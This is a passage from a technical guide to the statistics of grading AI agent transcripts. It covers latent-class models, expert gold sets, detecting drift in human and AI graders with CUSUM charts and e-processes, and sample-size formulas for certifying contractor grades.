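independent ones, which can never exceed $1/\rho$. On the easier set of items, ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

A statistical model that assumed independence was meant to estimate the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. Its 95% interval missed the true share in all 42 combinations of model, prompt and item set. It also underestimated the judge's total error rate in every combination, typically by 31 percentage points.

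Their alternative, the beta-binomial model, gives each item its own probability of passing, drawn from one distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. This adds one unknown, $\rho$. Three verdicts per item are enough to determine the answer if $\rho$ is known. Otherwise, four verdicts can leave two solutions, and five are almost always enough.

On the easier items, the new model's 95% intervals for the share of correct answers and for the judge's rate of wrongful acceptance each contained the true value about 90% of the time. The intervals for wrongful acceptance were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with four under the independence model. That width seems about right when ten verdicts carry less information than two independent ones would, but an evaluator could not certify anything with intervals that wide.

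Zhang and Martinez also ran simulations that happen to use the error rates of the running example, 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity, with 250 items. Nothing in these simulations is specific to AI. The table gives the error in the estimated total error rate, whose true value is 25%, with ten verdicts per item:

| Correlation | Independence model: error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Beta-binomial: error | Coverage of 95% intervals |
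| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.2 points | 96% | −0.2 points | 96% |
| 0.25 | −2.1 | 59% | +0.4 | 95% |
| 0.50 | −8.7 | 1% | −1.6 | 88% |
| 0.75 | −16.8 | 0% | −10.0 | 56% |

The beta-binomial model therefore corrects well for moderate correlation but poorly for strong correlation. To use it with human graders, the evaluator would have to treat five or more contractors as interchangeable, because asking one person to grade the same long transcript five times would mostly test that person's memory.

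The most cautious approach drops the independence assumption altogether. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer show that the graders' verdicts are then consistent with any pass rate between 0% and 100%, however many graders there are, because the graders might respond in exactly the same way to successes and failures. Assuming only that successes get at least as many passes as failures doesn't help, since that still allows them to get equally many.

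Outside evidence about accuracy is what narrows the range. If sensitivity is at least $a$ and specificity at least $b$, and contractors pass a share $p$, the true pass rate must satisfy

$$\frac{p+b-1}{b} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{p}{a}.$$

For the toxic texts, this gave a range of 46.8% to 74.4% around a true rate of 65.0%, using cautious lower limits on each AI model's accuracy. When only the number of "toxic" votes per text was available, and not which models cast them, the range widened to 30.8% to 78.8%. An evaluator should store every verdict with the contractor's identifier, because a vote count doesn't show whether the votes came from good graders or bad ones.

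In the running example, the gold set gave lower limits of about 83% for sensitivity and 79% for specificity. With these limits, the contractors' pass rate of 46% implies a true pass rate between 32% and 55%. The regression estimator gave a narrower interval, 36% to 45%, from the same 200 expert grades, and it also doesn't assume independence. So the bounds are worth using only when the expert grades are for other trajectories, such as an earlier agent's, and the evaluator is willing to assume that contractors are at least as accurate now as they were then.

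### Adding gold items to the model

Gold items are easy to add to a latent-class model. In the first step, instead of calculating the probability for a gold item, the evaluator fixes it at 1 if the experts passed the trajectory and 0 if they failed it. The second step doesn't change. Even a few gold items are enough to identify which hidden group is the successes, and they reduce the number of contractors needed. With gold items, Zhang and Martinez's model needs only two verdicts per item and no longer requires the assumption that J is positive.

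But gold items don't correct a model's wrong assumptions. Suppose experts grade a random 100 of the 1,000 trajectories in the example with convincing failures. About six of those 60 failures will be in the gold set, and the model will count them correctly. It will still count the other 54 as successes, because three contractors passed them and the model assigns almost no probability to all three being wrong. Its estimate of the pass rate falls only from about 46% to 45%. The difference estimator, applied to the same 100 expert grades, would give 40% on average.

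The gold items are more useful as a test of the model. About 35 of the 100 will be unanimous passes. The model predicts that experts will confirm all of them, but experts will reject about six, which is too many to attribute to chance. An evaluator with very little expert time could have experts grade just 20 randomly drawn unanimous passes, with a 98% chance of finding at least one that they reject. The evaluator can run the same test on every combination of verdicts by comparing the model's predicted success rate with the rate at which experts pass those trajectories.

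A study of software comments shows how easy it is to miss such a warning. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, sorted about 35,000 comments by the kind of help that programmers had received from AI. Two AI models labelled all the comments, and the Dawid-Skene method combined the labels, using 400 human-labelled comments to set the starting values. Two graders and seven categories give only 48 free proportions to estimate 90 unknowns, so the results depended heavily on the starting values and other built-in assumptions.

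The combined labels agreed fairly well with another 100 human-labelled comments, with an AC1 of 0.70 for the type of task, but the totals were less reassuring. People had put 4% of a random sample of 500 in code enhancement and about 5% in bug fixing, whereas the combined labels put 15% and 1% in those categories. Al Mujahid and colleagues interpret the larger figures as evidence about how programmers use AI. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps that large in a sample of that size, so it seems more likely that the AI models and the people applied the categories differently.

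Where J was positive, Zhang and Martinez cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 points to 2.7 by revealing the true labels of 10% of items. However, they chose those items so that their share of correct answers matched the full set's, which an evaluator can't do without already knowing it. The labels also did not improve the model's ranking of the remaining items by how likely they were to be correct. Zhang and Martinez conclude that if a random labelled sample is available and only the overall rate matters, estimators that rely on the sampling design need fewer assumptions.

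### What these models are good for

The strongest reason to use a latent-class model is that it makes better use of several contractors' verdicts than a majority vote does. In the worked example, it gave the same verdict as one careful contractor, where a majority vote would have followed two lenient ones. The benefit depends on how independent the contractors are. In Zhang and Martinez's simulations, where all the graders were equally good, ten independent verdicts raised the share of items classified correctly from 86% to almost 100%. With a correlation of 0.90 between graders, ten verdicts were no better than one.

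The models can also rank contractors without any expert time. They are good at finding people who click at random, since a random clicker agrees with others only by chance. But they can underrate the best contractors. Suppose a fourth contractor with 90% sensitivity joined the three in the example and correctly marked all 60 convincing failures as failures. The model would count those 60 verdicts as mistakes and estimate this contractor's sensitivity at about 78%. An evaluator who dismissed the contractor with the lowest estimated sensitivity would lose the only one who recognized those failures. If a contractor ranks low because of strictness, an expert should check some of the disputed verdicts before the evaluator acts on the ranking.

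That example also shows that error rates estimated without gold items measure how well each contractor fits the pool's consensus. This is the same as accuracy if the contractors apply the expert standard and make independent mistakes. But if the pool has collectively misread the rubric, a contractor can score 95% and still disagree with the experts on every trajectory the misreading affects. An evaluator therefore can't use these figures to certify that a contractor's grades match the expert standard.

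The success probabilities can also guide active selection. Values near 50% mark trajectories on which the contractors' verdicts conflict, but trajectories with unanimous verdicts also need a reasonable chance of selection, because the contractors may all have made the same mistake.

Having three contractors grade all 2,000 trajectories, instead of one, means buying 4,000 more grades. If a contractor grade costs a tenth as much as an expert grade, the same money would buy 400 expert grades and triple the gold set. If it costs a fiftieth as much, the money would buy only 80 expert grades, and the overlapping grades start to look worthwhile. Having three contractors grade only a few hundred trajectories costs less and is enough to find the careless contractors.

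An evaluator with both overlapping grades and a random gold set can combine the two approaches. The model's success probability for each trajectory replaces the single contractor grade in the regression estimator, with cross-fitting if the gold verdicts were used to fit the model. The gold set then corrects the total even if shared mistakes have biased the model's probabilities.

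## How can a change in grading be detected after certification?

After certification, experts have to keep grading a small share of the work to detect changes that could make the certificate out of date. The certificate only describes how contractors graded while the evaluator was collecting the gold set. Contractors may later tire or learn shortcuts, such as reading only the agent's final message. Some may leave, and their replacements may apply the rubric differently. A change over time in how graders apply the standard is called grader drift. Even if contractors grade as before, the certificate can go out of date because the evaluator revises the rubric, the experts' standard shifts, or a new agent produces different transcripts.

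### How much do human graders change?

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied human reviews of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked on every batch, and a second joined in May and scored about half of each batch from then on. The second reviewer's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first's on the same batches. The raw average therefore stayed flat, but adjusting for who scored each recording showed that the agent had improved by about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

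No single adjustment for strictness would have worked. The new reviewer was much stricter than the old one about matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but nearly the same on whether the video froze. On the batches both reviewers graded, the new one reported critical failures about two percentage points less often. Zhang and Esposito could measure these differences only because of that overlap. If both reviewers had become more lenient together, the scores would have looked the same as if the agent had improved.

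Agreement can also fall within a stable team. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, though it was still a respectable 0.76 for the whole project. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, most consistently for two of the students, possibly because they were paying less attention. They also sped up, but speed did not predict agreement.

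Timing was the best predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend finishing each batch within a short window. The students could not see each other's labels, but people who label the same tweet in the same minute may be sitting together and talking, which would raise agreement without necessarily raising accuracy. The study had no expert labels to show whether accuracy fell along with agreement.

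Accuracy can also drop within a single session. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, analysed CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowdworkers each labelled 200 images. Eighteen workers, under 1% of the total, were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. A few of those drops could be chance, but nine of the 18 workers had passed the dataset's attention checks, so such checks are not enough to catch this kind of decline.

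Studies of exam scoring suggest that drift can stay small. *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts* compared raters in a large testing programme with experts on the same student responses and found no collective change in accuracy over time, although individual raters varied from day to day. Measurement Inc., a scoring company, reports in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* that essay raters became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others, with a cumulative effect of less than one point on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. The company has an interest in that conclusion. Exam programmes also often check their raters continuously, so neither result shows how contractors would behave if nobody were checking.

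### Fixed anchors and fresh gold items

An evaluator can check current grading with two kinds of seeded items, which are trajectories in the contractors' normal work that also have expert verdicts. Fixed anchors are old trajectories with settled verdicts, and contractors regrade the same ones at intervals. Fresh gold items are randomly sampled from current work, and experts grade them as they come in.

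Because an anchor never changes, a change in its grades must come from the contractors. Fresh items also reflect changes in the agents' transcripts and in the experts:

| What changes | Errors on fixed anchors | Errors on fresh gold items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contractors become more lenient | More wrongful passes | More wrongful passes |
| Contractors recognise the anchors | Fewer errors | No change |
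| A new agent's failures look more convincing | No change | More wrongful passes |
| Experts become stricter | No change | More apparent wrongful passes |

If errors rise only on the fresh items, experts can regrade some old gold trajectories without seeing their earlier verdicts. If they now fail many that they once passed, the expert standard has changed. If their verdicts stay the same, the new transcripts are the more likely cause, as with the differences between agents described earlier. When the rubric is revised, experts must regrade the anchors under the new rules before anyone uses the anchors to count errors.

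Scorers for NAEP, the national assessment of US school students, regrade responses from previous years, and staff add notes to the training materials when a new type of response appears. NCES, the federal statistics agency that runs the assessment, requires agreement with the earlier scores to be within 8 percent of the previous year's agreement between raters on two- and three-point items. A rule like this would be too loose on its own for contractor grades, because the extra disagreements could all be wrongful passes, which would move the pass rate by 8 points.

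Choosing anchors by their old grades can make grading seem to have drifted when it has not. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show this for exam responses chosen by their old score, and it can also happen with pass or fail grades. Suppose contractors with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity graded an agent whose true pass rate is 5%. Months later, the evaluator picks 100 trajectories they passed and 100 they failed, and other equally accurate contractors regrade them. The old pass rate in this sample is 50% by design, but the new one will be about 24%, so contractors will seem to have become much stricter. The rate drops because three quarters of the old passes were mistakes, and most of those will not recur.

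Donoghue and Sgammato instead take the responses that got a given score the first time and compare their new scores with the scores a second rater originally gave them. An evaluator who has expert verdicts can avoid the problem by choosing anchors by those verdicts rather than by the contractors' old grades.

Regrading without expert verdicts is a weaker check. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, two people labelled text from research papers as annoying or not. Each labelled 80 items twice without knowing it. On one group of papers, one person's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches. Among that person's repeats, two changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which could easily be chance. A rise of 4.4 points would produce only three or four changes in 80 repeats, so a small set of repeats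 can miss a near doubling in how often someone uses a rare label.

### Hidden questions and pay

Contractors who recognise an anchor can take extra care with it or remember its correct grade. Long transcripts are memorable, and anchors from an old agent may stand out among a new agent's work. The evaluator can reduce the risk by never giving a contractor the same anchor twice, retiring anchors after a few uses, and formatting anchors like current work. Fresh gold items avoid the problem if the evaluator draws them after the contractors submit their grades.

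Many companies also use hidden gold questions to decide pay. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model an annotator who gets a bonus for scoring well enough on them. If effort were fixed, luck would quickly matter less to who gets the bonus, because the variance in who passes would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, $n$. But an annotator who knows that a longer test is more reliable can reduce their effort until their work is only just good enough to pass. The variance then shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$.

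Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions should look like ordinary work and have answers that are certain. In an experiment with 90 annotators, they compared these hidden questions with obvious checks like "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every hidden question right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who missed one, and this gap was larger than the gap for the obvious checks. This is evidence that hidden questions work better for identifying careful people, but it doesn't establish that a bonus makes people more careful.

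The suggested number of gold questions, between a few tens and a hundred, is practical for short texts. But at 20 minutes per trajectory, grading 100 gold trajectories would take each contractor more than 33 hours. Bonuses for grading trajectories would therefore have to depend on far fewer of them, so luck would affect the bonuses more.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for AI annotators, recommends about 100 fixed audit items, including borderline cases because they are sensitive to drift. Borderline cases are not a fair basis for docking a contractor's pay, though, so an evaluator can use clear cases to assess individuals and add adjudicated borderline cases to monitor the whole pool.

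### The CUSUM chart

Once seeded items are coming in, the evaluator needs a rule for deciding when errors have become too common. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from one item to the next. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives a version for outcomes with two possible values. To monitor wrongful passes, an evaluator would use only the seeded items that experts failed:

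1. The evaluator sets the baseline false-pass rate, $c_0$, and the smallest rate that would be unacceptable, $c_A$. In the running example the baseline is 15%, and the evaluator might want to detect a doubling to 30%.
2. The running total $C$ starts at zero.
3. If a contractor wrongly passes an item, the total rises by $\ln(c_A/c_0) = \ln(0.30/0.15) \approx 0.69$. If a contractor rightly fails it, the total changes by $\ln\frac{1-c_A}{1-c_0} = \ln(0.70/0.85) \approx -0.19$.
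4. If the total would fall below zero, the evaluator resets it to zero. Otherwise a long period of good grading would build up a credit that could hide a later change.
5. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a limit set in advance, here 4.6.

In symbols, $C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + W_t)$, where $W_t$ is the 0.69 or −0.19 for item $t$. Seven wrongful passes in a row would set off the alarm. At the baseline rate of 15%, the average step is about −0.06, so the total keeps returning to zero. If the rate doubles, the average step becomes

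$$0.30 \times 0.693 - 0.70 \times 0.194 \approx 0.072,$$

and the total needs roughly 4.6/0.072, or 64, expert-failed items to reach the limit. (The floor at zero shortens this a little, to about 55 on average.) If 5% of the work is seeded and experts fail 60% of the seeded items, only 3% of trajectories feed the chart. Detection then takes about 2,100 trajectories, which is more than the whole running example.

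A lower limit would make detection faster but false alarms more frequent. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, which applies the method to surgery, measures both detection speed and false-alarm frequency by average run length, the average number of observations before an alarm. With a limit of 4.6, a false alarm would occur about once every 2,300 expert-failed items, or some 77,000 trajectories. With a limit of 3, a false alarm would occur about once every 13,000 trajectories, and a doubled false-pass rate would take about 1,100 trajectories to detect. The lower limit is better for a project of a few thousand trajectories.

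Large changes show up much sooner. If the false-pass rate jumped to 60%, the rough calculation with the original limit puts detection at 14 expert-failed items, or about 450 trajectories. This chart would not detect contractors becoming too strict, so the evaluator needs a second one for the items that experts passed.

A chart for each contractor would help identify who has changed, but slowly. One person would have to grade about 2,100 trajectories before a doubling showed up, which is 700 hours of work at 20 minutes each. These charts can therefore reveal that someone has stopped reading, but are unlikely to reveal that someone has become a little careless.

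### Why repeated significance tests raise false alarms

Without a chart, an evaluator might run an ordinary significance test on each batch, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. Over 20 batches with no change in grading, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Testing all the data so far after each new item has the same problem. The 5% guarantee applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, so an evaluator who keeps testing will eventually get a significant result even if the grading hasn't changed.

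With an anytime-valid test, the evaluator can check for a change after every item. The usual tool is an e-process, which works like a bet against the claim that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with $1, and each new item multiplies the money by a factor whose average is at most 1 if the claim is true. In that case, by Ville's inequality (1939), the chance of ever reaching $100 is at most 1%.

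With the CUSUM weights, for example, each wrongful pass doubles the money and each correct fail multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. At the baseline rate, the average factor is 0.15 × 2 + 0.85 × (0.70/0.85), which is 1. The alarm threshold of 100 has a natural logarithm of 4.6, the same as the chart's alarm limit. The logarithm of the money has no floor at zero, so the e-process's guarantee has no time limit, whereas a CUSUM has that floor and will eventually raise a false alarm.

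Late changes are harder to detect because the money has no floor and can keep shrinking while the false-pass rate stays at baseline. After 200 expert-failed items at that rate, the logarithm of the money would be about −12. If the false-pass rate then doubled, the alarm would take roughly 230 more items instead of 64. An e-process that adjusts its bets to earlier results can lose less before a change. The evaluator can also restart the e-process at each new certificate, but each restart adds another 1% risk of a false alarm.

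Confidence sequences apply the same idea to estimates. The evaluator runs an e-process against every possible false-pass rate and, after each item, keeps the rates not yet ruled out. If the true rate is constant, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the sequence contains it. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, but the evaluator can stop as soon as one is narrow enough. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) also extends equivalence tests to e-processes, so an evaluator could renew a certificate as soon as the expert grades rule out a gap that is too large.

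### Did the system change, or the judge?

When a company uses an AI judge to score its product, scores may fall because the product got worse or because the judge's supplier updated the model without notice. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, used two sets of e-processes to monitor AI judges. One tests whether scores on new items have fallen. The other uses a fixed set of anchors with human scores, which the current judge re-scores one at a time, and tests whether the average gap between judge and human scores has moved from its starting value.

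If only the alarm on new items goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the other (the guard window), the method attributes the change to the judge. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so they are wrongly attributed to the judge only at the rate of ordinary false alarms. It is easier to wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the product, because a changed judge also affects the scores on new items, and that alarm may go off long before the anchor alarm.

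Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers and of summaries. Each run had 1,200 items, and any change to the judge came after item 300. The judge re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items. In one test, a newer, slightly more lenient model replaced the judge and raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the model stayed the same but a new prompt told it to be strict.

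| | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More lenient model: runs that detected it | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt: runs that blamed the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Median delay | 370 items | 205 items |
| False alarms with no change: anchor e-process | 3% | 3% |
| False alarms with no change: repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

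(The results for the stricter prompt use a guard window of 300 items.)

The z-test in the last row is an ordinary significance test on a rolling window of anchors, repeated after each new anchor. Li describes it as the usual industry practice. The Page–Hinkley test, a classical method, kept false alarms to 8% or less when carefully calibrated, but it detected the lenient model in only 8% of runs on assistants' answers and 40% of runs on summaries.

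In half of the runs with a stricter prompt, the product had also got worse. Li counts "judge" as the correct verdict there, because nobody can trust scores from a changed judge. So the method can show that a judge has changed, but not that the product also got worse.

The results also depended on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, only 4 of 60 runs on assistants' answers detected the lenient model. With 50 anchors and a larger, simulated change in the judge, 48 of 60 runs wrongly identified the product as the source of the change.

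All of this evidence is about AI judges. The mathematics would work for contractors too, but contractors, unlike most AI judges, can remember anchors. Re-scoring an anchor after every fifth item would add 20% to their work, and a gradual change in their grading would be harder to detect than a model's overnight change. For most evaluators of agents, it makes more sense to rely mainly on fresh gold items and keep a few anchors to help find the cause of an alarm.

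### After an alarm

The evaluator should first stop using new contractor grades under the old certificate and work out when the change began. The usual estimate is the last time the total on a CUSUM chart was at zero. This estimate is uncertain, so it is better to trust only batches that ended well before then. Records of new contractors, rubric edits and new agents can help narrow down the date.

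The next step is to have experts grade a new random sample from the suspect batches. The items that set off the alarm exaggerate the problem on average, since alarms tend to come when random variation adds to any real change. Those items shouldn't be the only basis for dismissing a contractor or deciding how large a correction to make.

Exam programmes then correct both the raters and the scores. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* lists retraining or dismissing raters and rescoring their work among the responses to poor performance on seeded items. Measurement Inc.'s *The Quest for Consistency* recommends erasing and redoing the scores most likely to be wrong, including those from raters who did badly on expert-scored responses.

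Regrading is necessary if people will use individual verdicts. If only the pass rate matters, correcting the rate for each period separately may be enough. Suppose the false-pass rate doubles halfway through 2,000 trajectories, while the true pass rate stays at 40%. Contractors would pass 45% in the first half and 54% in the second, or 49.5% overall. If the whole gold set came from the first half, the evaluator would subtract 5 points from the overall rate and report 44.5%. With gold items from both halves, the evaluator would subtract 5 points from the first half's rate and 14 from the second's, and get 40% on average.

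A gold set drawn at a constant rate throughout the project would give the correct overall error rate on average, even if nobody noticed the change, because it would include each period's errors in proportion. This is a strong reason to spread expert grading over the whole project. If the evaluator raises the sampling rate after an alarm, items drawn at the higher rate need lower weights because they were more likely to be selected.

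If the grading changed because of a misunderstanding, the evaluator can retrain the contractors using the seeded items they got wrong, then retire those items. Certification starts again, as it does after any retraining, with a new gold sample drawn from work done after the retraining.

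## How many expert-graded trajectories are enough?

The number depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Sometimes 59 expert grades are enough to show that contractors rarely disagree with experts. In the running example, about 190 would be enough to estimate a corrected pass rate with a margin of five points. But even if experts graded all 2,000 trajectories from each of two agents, that could be too few to confirm a two-point difference between the agents.

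| Claim | Expert grades needed | Example | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement is below $r$, after finding none | $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-r)$ | $r$ = 5%, or 1% | 59, or 299 |
| Agreement is $p$, give or take $w$ | $1.96^2\,p(1-p)/w^2$ | 90%, give or take 3 points | 384 |
| Agreement exceeds $p_0$, when it is truly $p_1$ | $\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$ | $p_0$ = 85%, $p_1$ = 90% | about 280 |
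| Pass rates match within a margin $\varepsilon$, when the true gap is $d$ and the disagreement rate is $D$ | $2.49^2\,(D-d^2)/(\varepsilon-d)^2$ | $\varepsilon$ = 10 points, $d$ = 5 points, $D$ = 13% | about 315 |
| Corrected pass rate is as precise as $n^*$ expert grades alone | $n^*(1-\rho^2)/(1-\rho^2 n^*/N)$ | $n^*$ = 200, $\rho^2$ = 0.70, $N$ = 2,000 | 65 |
| Agents A and B differ, when the true difference is $\Delta$ | $n^* = 2.80^2\,[\theta_A(1-\theta_A)+\theta_B(1-\theta_B)]/\Delta^2$ for each agent, then the row above | 50% against 40% | about 195 per agent |
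| Any claim that needs $k$ cases of a behaviour with prevalence $v$ | $k/v$ | 59 cases at 2% | 2,950 |
| Any claim about new tasks, with $m$ runs per task | Multiply by $1+(m-1)\rho_t$ | 4 runs, $\rho_t$ = 0.5 | 2.5 times as many |

(All rows assume a random gold set and 95% confidence. In the rows that assume a true value, the numbers give 80% power, which is the chance that the test succeeds if that value is right. $N$ is the total number of trajectories, $\rho^2$ the squared correlation between contractor and expert grades, $\theta$ a true pass rate, and $\rho_t$ the correlation between runs of the same task.)

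### Claims about agreement

If contractors disagreed with experts on 5% of trajectories, the chance of finding no disagreement in $n$ random ones would be $0.95^n$. That chance first falls below 5% at $n = 59$, so 59 agreements in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, a disagreement rate of 5% or more.

Under this plan, contractors fail if they disagree with the experts even once. Contractors who disagree only 1% of the time have a 45% chance of failing over 59 trajectories. The evaluator can instead allow one disagreement in 93 trajectories or two in 124, which gives the same protection against bad contractors. Contractors with a 1% disagreement rate then pass 76% or 87% of the time, respectively, instead of 55%. The evaluator has to choose the allowance before seeing any grades. In the running example, contractors disagree with experts on 13% of trajectories and would almost never pass any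 of these tests. They might still pass a test for a narrower kind of error, such as approving a run in which the agent deleted a user's files.

Estimating an agreement rate takes more grades. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, uses the formula in the table's second row and suggests planning for 50% when the rate is unknown. Planning for 50% would raise the number from 384 to 1,067 for a three-point margin. The calculator also corrects for finite populations, which lowers the 384 to about 322 if the claim covers only the 2,000 trajectories.

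To choose a sample size for showing that agreement exceeds a minimum, the evaluator has to guess the contractors' true agreement rate. *Sample sizes required*, from NIST's engineering handbook, derives a sample-size formula for the equivalent factory problem of testing whether the share of defective items meets a requirement. If true agreement is 90%, about 280 grades give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 85%. If true agreement is 87%, about 1,900 are needed, because the sample size grows with the inverse square of the gap between true agreement and the minimum. NIVEDI warns that this formula is unreliable for small samples and extreme proportions, where an exact binomial calculation is safer.

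The equivalence test works the same way, with the distance measured from the true gap to the margin. In the running example, contractors passed with a 10-point margin and 200 expert grades. If their true gap is 5 points, they had only about a 63% chance of passing, and raising that to 80% would take about 315 grades. Contractors with the same disagreement rate but no gap would need about 445 grades for an 80% chance of passing with a 5-point margin.

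### Claims about a corrected pass rate

The corrected pass rate uses the contractors' grades as well as the experts', so it needs fewer expert grades. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) derives how many are needed when AI judges supply the other grades, and the same algebra applies to contractors.

Suppose an evaluator without contractors would need $n^*$ expert grades. The variance of the estimated pass rate would be $\sigma^2/n^*$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single expert verdict. With $N$ contractor grades and $n$ expert grades, the variance has two parts, and the evaluator wants their sum to equal the same target:

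$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sigma^2 + \left(\frac{N}{n}-1\right)\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty that would remain if experts graded everything. The other term is the cost of predicting the ungraded verdicts from the contractors' grades. It shrinks as experts grade more, and it disappears if the contractors' grades predict the experts' perfectly. Cancelling $\sigma^2$ and solving for $n$ gives

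$$n = \frac{n^*(1-\rho^2)}{1-\rho^2\,n^*/N}.$$

In Kim's example, the target $n^*$ is 200, $\rho^2$ is 0.70 and there are 2,000 cheap grades, so experts need to grade 60/0.93, which rounds up to 65. With only 400 cheap grades, they need to grade 93. More cheap grades can't bring the number below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. When the correlation is weak, extra cheap grades barely reduce the number of expert grades needed. For a target of 100, Kim shows that doubling the cheap grades from 200 to 400 reduces the expert grades from 95 to 92 if $\rho^2$ is 0.1, and from 33 to 25 if it is 0.8.

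Solving for $n^*$ instead gives the effective sample size, the number of expert grades that would be equally precise without contractors:

$$n^* = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)}.$$

With the running example's $\rho^2$ of 0.55, this gives the earlier figure of about 390. Unlimited contractor grades would raise that only to 440.

Effective sample size can't exceed the number of trajectories, however good the contractors are. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* has an example from biology, in which researchers compare how common two types of pancreas cell are. Without predictions, they would need to label 785 cells. Their best predictor, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.98, could reduce that to about 16 at best, but with only 500 unlabelled cells they would still need to label 306.

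An evaluator who has no estimate of $\rho^2$ can calculate it from the contractors' sensitivity and specificity and a guess at the true pass rate $\theta$:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)\,J^2}{c\,(1-c)},$$

where $J$ is Youden's J and $c$ is the pass rate that contractors would report. For the contractors in the running example, $\rho^2$ would be 0.35 if the agent succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 0.55 at 40% and 0.18 at 5%. A plan that worked for one agent can therefore be far too small for another.

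Kim also considers two groups of 500 items, with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 expert grades, the best plan takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares this with another valid plan that needs 195, but that plan takes 150 of them from the first group, where the cheap grader is already reliable. By the same formula, sampling both groups at the same rate needs only about 101, so stratifying saves about seven grades. Kim's largest reported saving over uniform sampling is 12.9%, when the two values of $\rho^2$ are 0.8 and 0.1.

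### When cheap grades can at most double the value of expert ones

With unlimited cheap grades, each expert grade is as informative as $1/(1-\rho^2)$ expert grades used alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased estimator can do better when both grades are pass or fail and the gold set is a simple random sample. They also show that if the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time, but at a rate no higher than the evaluated model's own score, $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge's grades can at most double the effective number of expert grades.

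They interpret the condition to mean that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at its own task. They write mainly about AI judges but point out that the theorem covers any imperfect grader, including crowdworkers.

A rule that passed every trajectory would agree with the experts at a rate equal to the agent's pass rate. The theorem therefore applies whenever contractors agree with the experts no more often than that rule would. Swapping "pass" and "fail" changes neither the agreement nor the correlation, so the limit also applies to contractors who agree with the experts no more often than a rule that failed every trajectory would.

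| True pass rate | Contractors' agreement | Agreement from always giving the commoner verdict | Does the limit apply? | Most that an expert grade can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 85% | 95% | Yes | 1.2 |
| 40% | 87% | 60% | No | 2.2 |
| 90% | 89.5% | 90% | Yes | 1.5 |

(All rows assume contractors with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity.)

The theorem applies when an agent nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It doesn't apply to the running example, which is in the middle row, but the gain there is still only slightly more than double. Dorner and colleagues note that larger gains are possible when checking a task is much easier than doing it. This is often true of agent tasks, since a contractor may be able to run a program and see that it works without being able to write it.

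In the paper's experiments, AI judges from 2024 stayed below the factor of two except when the strongest ones judged a much weaker model. Using a judge's stated probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answer consistently helped, which is another reason to ask contractors how confident they are.

High agreement between contractors and experts doesn't guarantee that contractor grades will reduce the number of expert grades needed. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time and contractors pass a random 95% of its trajectories, they will agree with the experts 90.5% of the time, but adding their grades to 200 expert grades will not make the estimate of the agent's success rate any more precise.

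### Rare behaviours

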